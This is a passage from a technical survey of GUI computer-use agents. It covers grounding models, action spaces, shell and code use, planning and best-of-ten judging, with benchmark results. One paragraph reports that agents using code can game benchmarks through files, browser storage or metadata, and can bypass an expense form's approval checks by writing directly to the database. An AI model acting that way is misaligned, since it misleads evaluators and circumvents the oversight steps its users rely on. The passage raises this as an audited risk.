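Training a grounding model requires many labelled elements, and labelling them by hand is slow: each item in OSWorld-G took about half an hour. Labels are easier to get from the source code of web pages, but web pages contain few of the sliders, table cells and toolbars found in desktop software.

Xie, Deng and colleagues therefore built Jedi, a dataset of 4 million examples, largely from material with a machine-readable layout. For components such as sliders, they had a language model adapt sample code from standard interface libraries, then rendered the code and extracted each element's position. They collected icons from code repositories, websites and the program files of Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. For whole layouts, they used design templates, which include a box set by the designer for each element, and screenshots of real applications labelled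 by OmniParser. They also paired instructions with unrelated screenshots to make more than 2.6 million examples in which the model should decline.

Supervised fine-tuning on this data raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 31.4% to 54.1% on OSWorld-G and from 27.6% to 39.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro. A 3B version reached 50.9% and 36.1%. The examples of declining had little effect, since both models declined on only four of the 54 impossible items.

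The team then trained the 3B model on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the data, for the same number of steps each time. Accuracy was still rising at 100%. Adding more of one kind of data, such as components alone, gave erratic results, while adding more of the mixture gave steadier gains.

A second experiment separated knowledge of software from the ability to locate things on screen. The team rewrote every OSWorld-G instruction so that a person who had never used the program could follow it. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" became an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the "search settings" bar. Most models improved. Jedi-7B went from 54.1% to 63.8%, according to figures in *GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). At least some apparent grounding errors therefore come from not knowing, for instance, that a funnel icon means "filter", and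 a planner can help by describing how an element looks.

### GTA1: a reward for landing in the box

Supervised fine-tuning on coordinates usually teaches a model to reproduce the centre of an element. This penalises an off-centre answer even when the click would have worked. Yang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning (RL) with the benchmark's own criterion as the reward. For each screenshot and instruction, the model produces eight answers. An answer earns r = 1 if its point is inside the box and r = 0 otherwise, and its advantage is

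Aₙ = (rₙ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of the eight answers hit, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each hit has an advantage of about 1.73 and each miss about −0.58.

An incorrectly annotated box would reward wrong clicks, so the team first cleaned its data. It discarded an example if no element detected by OmniParser had an intersection over union of at least 0.3 with the annotated box. Intersection over union is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The team trained on about 70,000 examples.

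The 7B model started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which could already ground, and rose from 42.0% to 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The 32B model started from OpenCUA-32B and rose from 55.3% to 63.6%. The 7B model did worse with extra rewards, scoring 46.9% when training also rewarded written reasoning before the answer and 42.2% when it rewarded accurate boxes as well as accurate clicks. Reasoning did help on AndroidWorld, where the model also received the overall task and the history, raising task success from 39% to 44%.

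This training setup never rewards a model for declining, because every example has a target box. Neither GTA1 model declined any of the impossible items in OSWorld-G.

### GUI-ARP: a second look at part of the screen

On a very large screenshot, the target may cover only a small part of one visual token. *GUI-ARP* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends GUI-Actor-7B so that it can enlarge part of the image and try again. The system keeps the patches whose attention weight is at least 30% of the highest, groups neighbouring ones, and crops the region spanned by the centres of up to 20 groups. The crop is wider when attention is more scattered.

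The model also learns when to zoom. After a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning rewards it for accepting its first answer when that answer is right and for zooming when it is wrong. Another reward declines smoothly with distance from the centre of the target, so closer misses score higher. Each stage used only 2,400 examples, on top of the roughly one million screenshots used to train GUI-Actor.

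GUI-ARP scored 60.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, against 44.6% for GUI-Actor. When limited to one look at the screen, the same trained GUI-ARP model scored 50.7%, so about 10 of the 16 points came from zooming in. It zoomed in on 92.4% of ScreenSpot-Pro items but only 33.4% of items in ScreenSpot-v2, which has simpler screens. On ScreenSpot-v2, it scored slightly higher with one look (92.1%) than when it could zoom (91.8%), possibly because cropping removes context.

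Other teams also got good results by narrowing the search, using little data. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025), which repeatedly refines its focus, reached 52.8% with a 7B model and 18,500 examples. *GUI-C²* (2026) reached 46.4% with a 3B model and 4,624 examples.

### GroundGUI: distillation before RL

GTA1's reward has a weakness on hard items. If all eight answers miss, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that example. *GroundGUI* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this by putting a stage of distillation first.

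In that stage, a frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher. The teacher sees the correct box, both drawn on the screenshot and written in the prompt, while the student gets only the plain screenshot and the instruction. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's, so the student can learn even from an answer that misses. Errors in the hundreds digit count three times as much as errors in the units digit, and errors in the tens digit count twice as much, so training no longer treats all wrong digits alike. The next stage is RL with the hit-or-miss reward, using the same 12,000 examples.

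Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on ScreenRef, a new dataset of 586,000 screenshots and 633,000 instructions. Just under half of the examples come from screenshots with accessibility trees, page source or similar layout data. The rest come from YouTube tutorials. A program finds moments when part of the screen changes, and GPT-5.5 uses the frames and transcript to work out what the presenter did. A Qwen model then locates the target, and Claude Opus 5 takes over when the Qwen model's confidence is below 0.95. Much of the small model's skill therefore comes from larger models that can already ground well.

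The resulting 8B model scored 63.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 65.4% on OSWorld-G, up from 49.9% and 54.8% for its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Supervised fine-tuning on ScreenRef accounted for 12.5 points of the 14-point gain on ScreenSpot-Pro, and distillation and RL together added the other 1.5. Fine-tuning the same base model on other data raised its score less, to 52.8% with the ScaleCUA data and 58.5% with GroundCUA, another open dataset. Better data mattered more here than the new training method, although the method brought small gains on all five benchmarks tested.

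| Model | Size | Data for the training described | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 7B | 4 million examples | 39.5% | 54.1% |
| GUI-Actor | 7B | About 1 million screenshots | 44.6% | – |
| GTA1 | 7B | 70,000 examples | 50.1% | 55.1% |
| GTA1 | 32B | 70,000 examples | 63.6% | 65.2% |
| GUI-ARP | 7B | 2,400 examples in each of two stages | 60.8% | – |
| GroundGUI | 8B | 633,000 instructions, then 12,000 examples | 63.9% | 65.4% |

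The OSWorld-G scores are for the original instructions. GTA1 and GUI-ARP depend on more training data than their small datasets suggest, because both started from models already trained extensively in grounding.

### ScreenSpot-Pro from 2025 to 2026

GPT-4o hit 0.8% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, and an early Claude model for computer use hit 17.1%. UI-TARS-72B, a native agent from ByteDance, reached 38.1% in 2025. Later that year, GUI-ARP reached 60.8% with a tenth as many parameters as UI-TARS-72B. That is impressive, but UI-TARS-72B was a weak baseline for its size, since the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 53.3%.

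By September 2026 the leading general models were far ahead of these specialists. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% for that model, compared with 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Claude figure comes from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI marks the test "no tools", so Astra had no separate tool for cropping or enlarging the screenshot. It missed about 110 of the 1,555 targets.

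Xie, Deng and colleagues object that the benchmark is difficult partly because of extreme resolutions that people rarely use. It therefore tests precision well, but its scores are a poor guide to how often an agent misses on an ordinary laptop screen.

### Icons, drags and the gap between two letters

Icons without text remain much harder than labelled elements for the small open models. In office software, GroundGUI hit 89.8% of the text targets in ScreenSpot-Pro but 50.9% of the icons. GTA1-32B averaged 78.9% on text and 38.9% on icons across the whole benchmark. OpenAI doesn't give separate text and icon scores for Astra, but GTA1's scores imply that icons make up about 38% of the targets. Even if all of Astra's misses were icons, it would have hit about 81% of the icons.

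Instructions that identify an element by its position are also difficult. On UI-Vision, a benchmark of desktop software, GroundGUI scored 46.3% when the instruction named the element directly and 26.3% when it described its position relative to other elements.

Some actions need more precision than clicking a button. In one OSWorld-G item, the model must place the text cursor between the word "person" and the number "1", a target only a few pixels wide. GroundGUI got 57.2% of such fine-grained items right, compared with 77.0% of those that involve matching visible text. Yang and colleagues report that GTA1 has difficulty selecting custom foregrounds and backgrounds in the image editor GIMP.

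Dragging requires two correct points, and these benchmarks score only one. If a model hit each end 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 81% of drags right. Tracing a curve is harder still, because every point along it matters and a single box can't describe the correct path.

### From accurate clicks to finished tasks

When an agent's grounding is very poor, improving it lets the agent complete far more tasks. GPT-4o completed 5.0% of OSWorld tasks when it did its own grounding. When Jedi-7B handled the grounding, GPT-4o completed 22.7% in 15 steps and 27.0% in 100 steps.

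Once grounding is reasonable, the returns shrink. Yang and colleagues tested both sizes of GTA1 with two planners on OSWorld-Verified, allowing 100 steps:

| Grounding model | ScreenSpot-Pro | Tasks completed with o3 as planner | Tasks completed with GPT-5 as planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 50.1% | 53.1% | 61.0% |
| GTA1-32B | 63.6% | 55.4% | 63.4% |

A 13.5-point gain in grounding raised task success by a little over 2 points, or about eight tasks, which could be partly chance. Changing the planner raised it by about 8 points. In all four cases, the planner also chose among several proposed actions at each step. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports a similar test on another modular agent, in which replacing UI-TARS-7B with the 72B version of a newer grounding model, Holo1.5, raised success on OSWorld from 56.9% to 60.1%.

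Grounding scores measured in isolation can be misleading about task success. In the ScaleCUA experiment with higher training resolution, grounding in professional software improved while task success fell.

Multiplying click accuracy across steps doesn't predict task success either. If an agent hit 92.7% of its targets and could never recover from a miss, it would make 20 correct clicks in a row only about 22% of the time. Real agents do much better, because most buttons are larger than those in ScreenSpot-Pro and agents can often spot a miss in a new screenshot in time to correct it.

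An agent that clicks accurately can still fail at long tasks. On the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 72.6% partial completion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand changes on a screen, lists failures that the OSWorld 2.0 team had documented in earlier agents. These include forgetting constraints, missing information that arrived partway through a task, and skipping checks, none of which more accurate clicking would fix.

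## Writing the action: clicks, keystrokes and code

Once an agent has located cell C5 at (210, 237), the model still has to write the click in a form that the harness accepts. The accepted actions and their arguments make up the action space, which limits how much the agent can do in one turn. If the action space includes shell commands or programs, the agent may not need to click.

### From tokens to a mouse event

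A language model writes an action the way it writes a sentence, one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one. A response with tokens y₁ to y_K therefore has the probability

p(response | i, hₜ) = p(y₁ | i, hₜ) × p(y₂ | i, hₜ, y₁) × … × p(y_K | i, hₜ, y₁, …, y_K₋₁)

where i is the instruction and hₜ the history. The policy's probability for an action is the total over all the responses that end in that action. Each token depends on the ones before it, so reasoning that comes before the action can change where the click lands.

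For the spreadsheet task, a full response might look like this:

```
The June column has 130, 52 and 18, which add up to 200.
The total belongs in C5, so the next step is to select that cell.
```

{"action": "left_click", "coordinate": [210, 237]}
```

The last line is a tool call, a structured record that names an action and gives its arguments. The harness finds the call, checks that `left_click` is on its list of actions and comes with two numbers, and scales these coordinates up if it had shrunk the screenshot. It then passes the click to the operating system.

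### The actions available to Qwen-CUA

*Qwen-CUA* lists the agent's whole action space, which is short enough to show here with typical uses:

| Kind | Action | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | `type` | Enter text in a cell or field |
| Keyboard | `key` | Press Enter, or a shortcut such as Ctrl+S |
| Keyboard | `key_down`, `key_up` | Hold Ctrl while clicking several files |
| Mouse | `left_click`, `right_click`, `middle_click` | Press a button, open a context menu, open a link in a new tab |
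| Mouse | `double_click`, `triple_click` | Open a file, select a line of text |
| Mouse | `mouse_move` | Hover over an item to reveal a submenu |
| Mouse | `left_click_drag` | Drag a file or a slider to a new position |
| Mouse | `left_mouse_down`, `left_mouse_up` | Drag along a path, with movements in between |
| Mouse | `scroll`, `hscroll` | Move down a page or across a wide sheet |
| Control | `wait` | Give a page time to load |
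| Control | `screenshot` | Get a fresh image of the screen |
| Control | `terminate` | End the task and report success or failure |
| Control | `call_user` | Ask for information or confirmation |

Agents use the same keyboard and mouse actions as people, so one list of actions works in almost any program. Leaving out even a minor action can make some tasks impossible. For example, an agent can't Ctrl-click three separate files if it can't hold down a key, or trace a curve if it can only drag in a straight line.

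The control actions manage the attempt rather than operate the software. The agent can use `terminate` to report failure when a request is impossible. It earned credit on 28 of the 32 OSWorld-Verified tasks that the Qwen team counts as infeasible. The agent can use `call_user` when information is missing and as a safeguard before risky steps.

### The same click in other notations

Other developers write the same actions differently:

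| Notation | Selecting C5 | Entering the total |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | `{"action": "left_click", "coordinate": [210, 237]}` | `type` with the text 200, then `key` with Enter |
| OmegaUse | `Click(box=(210, 237))` | `Type(content='200')`, then `Hotkey(key=['enter'])` |
| PyAutoGUI | `pyautogui.click(210, 237)` | `pyautogui.write("200")`, then `pyautogui.press("enter")` |

OmegaUse is an agent from the Chinese company Baidu for both computers and phones. *OmegaUse* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines six actions that all platforms share: click, drag, scroll, type, wait and finish. `Click` means a left click on a desktop and a tap on a phone. Its `box` argument holds a single point, despite the name. Each platform also has a few of its own actions, such as keyboard shortcuts on desktops, hovering on web pages and a long press on phones. Sharing the core actions lets training on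 phone apps carry over to desktop programs. The list is smaller than Qwen-CUA's and has no action for holding a key or asking the user.

PyAutoGUI is a Python library for controlling the mouse and keyboard. In the tests for *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude models used Anthropic's own computer-use tool, while the other models wrote PyAutoGUI code. A single line of PyAutoGUI does the same thing as a tool call, but Python also allows several lines, arithmetic and loops, which most fixed lists of actions don't. However, the harness then has to run code whose effects are harder to check in advance than those of a `left_click`.

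### Bad calls, pauses and moving targets

Sometimes the model writes an action that the harness can't carry out. It may leave out a bracket, give one coordinate instead of two, or invent an action such as `click_cell`. The agent then loses at least a turn.

Developers deal with malformed calls partly in training. For OmegaUse's grounding model, Zhang and colleagues used the reward

R = w₁ × R_format + w₂ × R_position

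where R_format is 1 if a program can parse the output, R_position is the same hit-or-miss reward that GTA1 uses, and the weights balance the two. The Qwen team instead discards attempts that a malformed call has ruined. For each training task it samples up to 20 attempts and keeps the first 16 valid ones, so the model gets no direct penalty for bad syntax.

When the model writes its actions as code, the harness can also return useful errors. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba project to build an open computer-use system, describes a harness that checks each program's syntax, runs it, and sends the printed output and any error messages back to the model. A syntax check can't catch a valid action that does the wrong thing, such as typing 200 without pressing Enter, whatever notation the model uses.

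Timing also causes failures. If the harness takes the next screenshot too early, it may capture a half-open menu, and the model may act as if its click had no effect. A fixed pause after each action helps but slows the agent down. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 190 actions on OSWorld 2.0 when it took one per turn, so three-second pauses would add more than nine minutes. Agents can also issue a wait action themselves. OSWorld 2.0 reports that waiting made up 13.9% of all actions across the models it analysed.

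A longer pause doesn't help if the screen never stops changing. Six of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have this problem, including one on a booking page with a pop-up that keeps moving.

Such changes are common on a real person's computer. Zhou and colleagues point out that windows open, close and cover each other while the model is generating a response, and the user may be typing or moving the mouse at the same time. In one of their tests on a Mac, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max needed to inspect an Amazon page in the background but captured the page in front, which was from another shop.

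### Several actions in one turn

Selecting C5, typing 200 and pressing Enter takes three turns if the agent can take only one action per turn. With batching, the model writes all three actions in one response and the harness carries them out in order. This avoids two calls to the model, but the model doesn't see the result of the click before it types. If the click lands one row too high, the 200 replaces the 18 in C4 before the next screenshot arrives.

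The OSWorld 2.0 team tested two Claude models both ways, with the same limit of 500 turns. The figures are averages per task, apart from the completion rates:

| Model | Calls per turn | Binary completion | Partial completion | Turns | Tool calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 482 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 190.5 | 190.5 | $76 |
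| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | 597 | $34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 | $36 |

Batching cut the number of turns by nearly half for both models. With batching, Opus 4.8 finished about two more tasks, which could easily be chance. Opus 4.7 finished four or five more, but its partial score was almost the same.

Batching saved turns more than money. Both models made about twice as many tool calls or more when they could batch them, and the cost per task fell by only 5% or 6%. The extra calls also complicate the comparison, because an agent that batches can do more work in the same 500 turns.

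Turn counts aren't comparable between agents with different action spaces. In the Qwen team's figures for OSWorld 2.0, Qwen-CUA averaged 219 turns, compared with 84 for GPT-5.5 and 106 for Opus 4.8, but Qwen-CUA takes one action per turn, while the other two can take several.

### From batches to programs

In a batch, the model has to choose every action in advance. Zhou and colleagues describe a batch as "a program without control flow", meaning that it has no conditions or loops. A program that has them can close a dialog box only if one appears, fill in three fields for every row of a table, or stop if the page doesn't show "Saved", all without another call to the model.

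A program can also skip the interface. If the agent has access to the file, this code fills in the June total:

```
import openpyxl
book = openpyxl.load_workbook("Supplies.xlsx")
sheet = book.active
sheet["C5"] = "=SUM(C2:C4)"
book.save("Supplies.xlsx")
```

With this code, the agent doesn't need to find C5 on the screen or read the digits above it. However, the openpyxl library stores the formula without calculating it, so a grader that reads only stored values would find no total in C5 until a spreadsheet program opened and saved the file.

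Many useful programs combine both routes. In one of the OpenGCUA team's examples, GPT-6 Astra's program for sending an email reply copied the draft out of the email window, compared it with a saved version and clicked Send only if the two matched. In another, the program clicked through seven sections of a website and checked after each click that the right section was active. Astra also used code to prepare images. To inspect a 3D object, it collected 25 views, cropped them and arranged them on one numbered sheet, so it needed only one new image.

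OpenAI's developer guide also began recommending short programs over separate mouse and keyboard calls when the company released GPT-6 Astra, according to Zhou and colleagues.

### OpenGCUA: adding a shell, then code

Zhou and colleagues tested eight models in October 2026 on the 82 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that don't need internet access. In the baseline, the models could use only the mouse and keyboard, though they could batch several actions together. In the full OpenGCUA design, the model writes one Python program per turn, which can mix PyAutoGUI actions with shell commands. The model also decides when to take a new screenshot and keeps a list of what remains to be done.

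Average partial completion rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, and the number of turns fell by an average of 53%. Every model improved on both measures. The strongest models gained the least. Astra's partial completion rose from 67.1% to 75.7%, while GLM-5.3-Flash's rose from 29.6% to 64.9%. Binary completion also rose, from 36.6% to 46.3% for Astra.

The team also tested some of the steps between the two designs, which makes it possible to see where the gains came from. These are partial completion scores:

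| Model | Mouse and keyboard, batched | With a shell added, still batched | Programs combining both | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0% | 50.9% | 56.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9% | 57.2% | 62.4% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 65.7% | – | 70.1% |

More than half of each model's improvement came from having a shell. Writing programs instead of batches added another 5 to 7 points for the three models tested. The remaining features added less than 2 points, which may be noise, since the team describes these as selected runs.

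Fewer turns didn't always mean less text. Astra used a third as many turns in the full design but wrote about as much text as before, at 32,000 tokens per task, while Opus 5 cut its output from 378,000 tokens to 89,000.

### StateAct: an agent with almost no mouse

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), a system from Salesforce, goes further by giving its main agent a shell, Python and a file editor, but no mouse, keyboard or live view of the screen. When the main agent needs to click something, it hands the job to a separate agent that works from screenshots. Another agent handles web pages, mostly by running scripts and reading the page's structure.

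With Claude Opus 4.8 as the model, StateAct reached 26.9% binary and 61.6% partial completion on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 20.6% and 54.8% for the same model in the benchmark's own harness. StateAct cost about $8 per task, compared with about $72 for the benchmark's harness. Its main agent called the screenshot agent in only 28 of the 108 tasks.

Direct access to files doesn't explain all of the gain. StateAct also checks the saved result separately and manages long histories. Partial completion fell to 57.5% without the check and to 58.7% without the history management. It fell further, to 51.3%, when the team gave the main agent a mouse and removed the screenshot agent.

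Using only a shell was worse than using only the screen. With only a shell, Opus 4.8 got 15.7% binary and 45.9% partial completion. This version lacked a web agent and a final check as well as the screenshot agent, so being unable to click doesn't explain the whole drop.

StateAct barely helped on short tasks. It completed 78.4% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, against 77.3% for the same model working through the screen. This makes sense if code helps mainly by replacing long runs of clicks, which short tasks don't have.

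Exact access to data doesn't guarantee the right answer either. In 38 of the 79 tasks that StateAct didn't fully complete, the main cause was that the agent worked out a wrong value or misunderstood the instruction. The final check approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, because it could confirm that a file existed in the right place but often repeated the agent's mistake about what the file should contain.

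### CUA-Universe: learning when to use commands

A model may have a command line and not know how to use it well. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Universe*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 4,923 successful attempts that mixed clicks with commands. They then tested it on 244 OSWorld tasks, with and without a command line:

| Model | Mouse and keyboard only | With a command line | Change in points |
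|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before this training | 21.7% | 24.6% | +2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after this training | 23.4% | 40.2% | +16.8 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 40.6% | 43.3% | +2.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.7% | 54.5% | +0.8 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 55.7% | 59.0% | +3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 68.0% | +1.2 |

Almost all of the gain from training came from using commands, and the model's clicking hardly improved. Using commands also reduced the model's average number of turns from 39.6 to 28.6.

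The result has limits. When the agent had the command line, it was also told where the task's input file was, which it otherwise had to find. And eight of the 16 training applications were the ones in OSWorld. When Shi and colleagues trained the model only on the other eight, its score in the word processor LibreOffice Writer rose from 34.8% to 39.1%, while training on all 16 raised it to 52.2%. The model apparently learned much of its skill from practice with particular programs.

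When an agent uses both routes on one document, the window may keep showing the old version after a script changes the file. The script would then appear to have failed in the next screenshot, and saving from that window could undo the script's work. CUA-Universe includes small programs that refresh the window after each outside change.

*OS-Helix* (2026) also trains a single model to use both clicks and code, starting with attempts recorded from a stronger model.

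### When a shell makes an agent worse

The Qwen team gave Qwen-CUA access to Bash, a common shell, and tested it on MyPCBench, which has 184 tasks on a simulated person's desktop. The average number of turns fell from 63.6 to 49.1, but the share of tasks fully completed also fell, from 58.7% to 55.1%. The older Qwen3.7's completion rate fell further, from 51.6% to 41.8%. According to the team, the models hadn't learned when to switch between the screen and Bash, so they sometimes used Bash when the screen would have worked better.

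That seems to conflict with OpenGCUA, where a shell helped every model tested. Differences between the tasks may be part of the reason. MyPCBench relies heavily on 17 simulated web applications, whose data a shell may not be able to reach, while the OpenGCUA tests left out every task that needed the internet. Training is another likely reason, at least for Qwen-CUA, which learned to use only the mouse and keyboard.

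*OSWorld 2.0* found a related pattern in how different models approached their tasks. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, and scored zero in 19% of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on that kind of work and about 37% on the screen, and scored zero in 31%. MiniMax M3 switched between approaches most often and scored zero in 45%.

Wavering may waste turns or leave work half finished in two places. But weaker models probably also switch because their first approach has failed. The analysis covers one attempt per task for each model, and the team doesn't claim that wavering caused the failures.

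### Should an agent click at all?

The main argument for clicking is that the same mouse and keyboard actions work in nearly any program, while code needs a separate way to control each one. Some work is also mainly visual. An agent has to look at the result to judge whether a chart looks crowded or a photo has been cropped well.

Code can be faster and more exact than clicking. *HybridCUA* (2026) gives file handling, text editing and repeated operations as examples of work that can take many clicks but only a few lines of code. Each click is also a chance to make an error that spoils later steps. In the office study by Artificial Analysis, code was slightly more accurate than the browser and much cheaper.

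Yang and colleagues add a more theoretical argument for direct access to files and data. Different states can produce identical screenshots. If the user had asked for a formula in C5, typing the number 200 there would fail the task, but no model could tell that from the screenshot alone.

The argument is sound for a single screenshot but weaker for an agent that can act. Clicking C5 displays its contents in the formula bar, so the agent can answer the question in one more turn. But checking 500 cells that way would take hundreds of actions, while a script could do it in one turn.

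An agent that uses code can also take shortcuts the user didn't intend. The OSWorld 2.0 team audited its tasks for ways an agent could earn credit without doing what the user asked, such as exploiting files, browser storage or a project's metadata. Outside a benchmark, an expenses form may check spending limits or record who approved a claim. An agent that writes directly to the database behind the form could produce the right entry but bypass those steps. And if the task is to test whether the form works, writing to the database leaves the form untested.

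Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), a start-up's blog post from July, argues more broadly that agents use huge amounts of reasoning to avoid the interface, with methods that don't carry over to real graphical work. It calls the reliance on larger models and more tokens a dead end. The criticism is a fair warning about scores, because a result obtained with a shell is weak evidence of how well an agent can operate a screen. But agents have since improved at working through the screen as well. In the OpenGCUA tests, Astra completed 36.6% of the 82 offline tasks using only the mouse and keyboard, and Opus 5 completed 29.3%. The best result that Steelman Labs cited was 20.6%, on the full set of 108 tasks.

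### Clicking as a fallback

The Qwen team built an agent that only clicks and types, but the team describes visual control as the "universal grounding and fallback layer of a hybrid agent". Such an agent would use code for precise or repetitive work, structured tools where they exist, and the screen for everything else.

Zhou and colleagues use a similar order on real computers, partly to avoid disturbing the user. Their harness first tries to operate an element through the accessibility tree, which doesn't move the pointer. If that fails, it sends a click to a specific window, in the background if the system allows it. It takes over the visible mouse and keyboard only as a last resort, after coordinating with the user.

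A fallback that an agent rarely uses can still determine whether a task succeeds. The StateAct team replaced Opus 4.8 with its own smaller model in the screenshot agent and left the main agent unchanged. On OSWorld-Verified, whose tasks are short, partial completion fell only from 81.9% to 81.1%. On OSWorld 2.0, where the main agent had handed just 1.1% of its steps to the screenshot agent, partial completion fell from 61.6% to 43.2%.

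## Choosing the next step and keeping track of a long task

An agent that can read the screen, click accurately and write valid actions still has to choose which action to take. Planning here means choosing an action with later actions in mind. On a long task it also requires memory, because the right next step may depend on something the screen showed a hundred turns earlier.

Suppose cell C4 of the supplies workbook is empty and the missing figure, 18 for tape in June, is in an email from the supplier. The agent has to find the email, enter the figure in C4 and save. A plan for this can take three forms, which differ in what the system produces while the email is open:

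| Form of plan | Output while the email is on the screen |
|---|---|
| Implicit in the next action | A click on the workbook's icon in the taskbar |
| Written in the model's reasoning | "Tape was 18 in June. Switch to the workbook, select C4, enter 18 and save", then the same click |
| Held by a separate planner | The planner keeps the list of steps and writes "click the Supplies.xlsx icon in the taskbar"; a grounding model returns the point |

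With an implicit plan, the output doesn't mention C4 or the figure, so the model has to work out the remaining steps again from the history on the next turn. A written plan becomes part of the history, so later turns can build on it. Liu and colleagues trained ScaleCUA to work in all three arrangements. It can write an action directly, reason first, or only locate elements for another model that plans.

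Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, in *Co-EPG*, define the arrangement with a separate planner as two functions. In the notation used earlier, where i is the instruction, hₜ the history and oₜ the current screenshot, they are

(description, action type, text to enter) = planner(i, hₜ)

(x, y) = grounding model(oₜ, description)

If the planner writes "the supplier's email" and the inbox shows two emails from that supplier, the grounding model cannot determine which one the task needs.

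### Reasoning before each action

The simplest way to improve planning is to have the model write its reasoning before it acts. This added 5 points on AndroidWorld in the GTA1 experiments. *OS-Symphony* (2026), which describes a framework with separate models for reasoning and locating screen elements, found that results generally improved with the planner's size and reasoning ability.

More reasoning brings smaller gains once a model is already good. *Qwen-CUA* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.0% on OSWorld-Verified with about 3,600 output tokens per task, and 83.3% at a higher effort level with 21,800. The higher level used six times as many tokens and completed about 12 more tasks.

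Long reasoning can also be a sign that an attempt is going badly. On OSWorld 2.0, Qwen-CUA generated about 245,000 tokens per task on average, but only 161,000 on the tasks where it earned any credit. The larger Qwen-CUA-Max generated 135,000 per task and scored higher.

### Planners, grounding models and managers

Pairing a planner with a grounding model produced the largest improvement of any method here, at least for planners that clicked inaccurately. According to results collected by Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 completed 23.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks alone and 51.0% with Jedi-7B as its grounding model, both with 100 steps. Much of that gain probably came from more accurate clicking rather than better planning.

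Some frameworks add another layer above the planner. In Agent S2, an open-source framework, a manager divides the task into subgoals and a worker carries them out. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) removed the manager and let the worker revise its plan at any step. With GPT-5, the success rate on OSWorld rose from 48.8% to 57.9%. Model calls per task fell from 74 to 41, and the average time fell from 39 minutes to 19.

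The team argues that current models can keep a short plan in their own context, and that a manager's subgoals can become outdated. In the email task, the manager might write "enter 18 in C4" just before the supplier sends a correction to 19. A worker that follows the subgoal would enter the old figure. The team then added a coding agent that the worker can call for bulk edits and file changes. This raised the score to 62.6%, and the resulting system is called Agent S3.

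### Several proposals for one step

A single bad step can make a task fail. When solving a math problem, a model can try several complete solutions before committing to one. Yang and colleagues point out that a computer-use agent usually can't do this, because it can't undo the effects of many of its actions.

GTA1 instead compares proposals before carrying any of them out. At each step:

1. The planner receives the instruction, the history and the current screenshot, and writes K proposals, each with its reasoning.
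2. A judge, which can be the same model, picks the one that best fits the user's request and the current screen.
3. If the chosen action needs a position, the grounding model finds it. The harness then carries out that one action.

With o3 as planner and eight proposals per step, success on the original OSWorld rose from 41.3% to 43.4% with a limit of 50 steps and from 43.4% to 45.2% with a limit of 100, a gain of about seven tasks in each case.

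Those gains are small compared with what independent proposals could offer. If each proposal had a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, at least one of eight would be right more than 99.9% of the time. But proposals from one model tend to contain the same mistakes, and the judge may not pick the right one. If all eight proposals wrongly put the tape figure in the May column, choosing between them can't help.

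The method helped a weaker agent more. UI-TARS-1.5-7B performed better with 32 proposals per step and 15 steps than with one proposal per step and 100 steps. It also took much less time, because the model can generate the proposals in parallel.

### Ten attempts and a judge

An agent that chooses among proposals still follows only one route through the task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues instead run several complete attempts in parallel from the same starting state and keep the best one.

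The hard part is telling which attempt is best, since each contains dozens of screenshots and most of what they show is irrelevant. The team's method, Behavior Judge, first turns each attempt into a short narrative. For every action, a VLM receives the screenshots from before and after it and describes what changed. If the action used the mouse, the harness marks the pointer's position on the first screenshot and adds an enlarged crop from the second, which helps show when a click, such as one on Save, did nothing. The judge then receives all the narratives, along with the first and last screenshot of each attempt, and picks the best attempt by answering a single multiple-choice question.

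| Agent S3 on OSWorld, 100 steps | One attempt | Best of ten, chosen by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| Five attempts each by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 72.6% |

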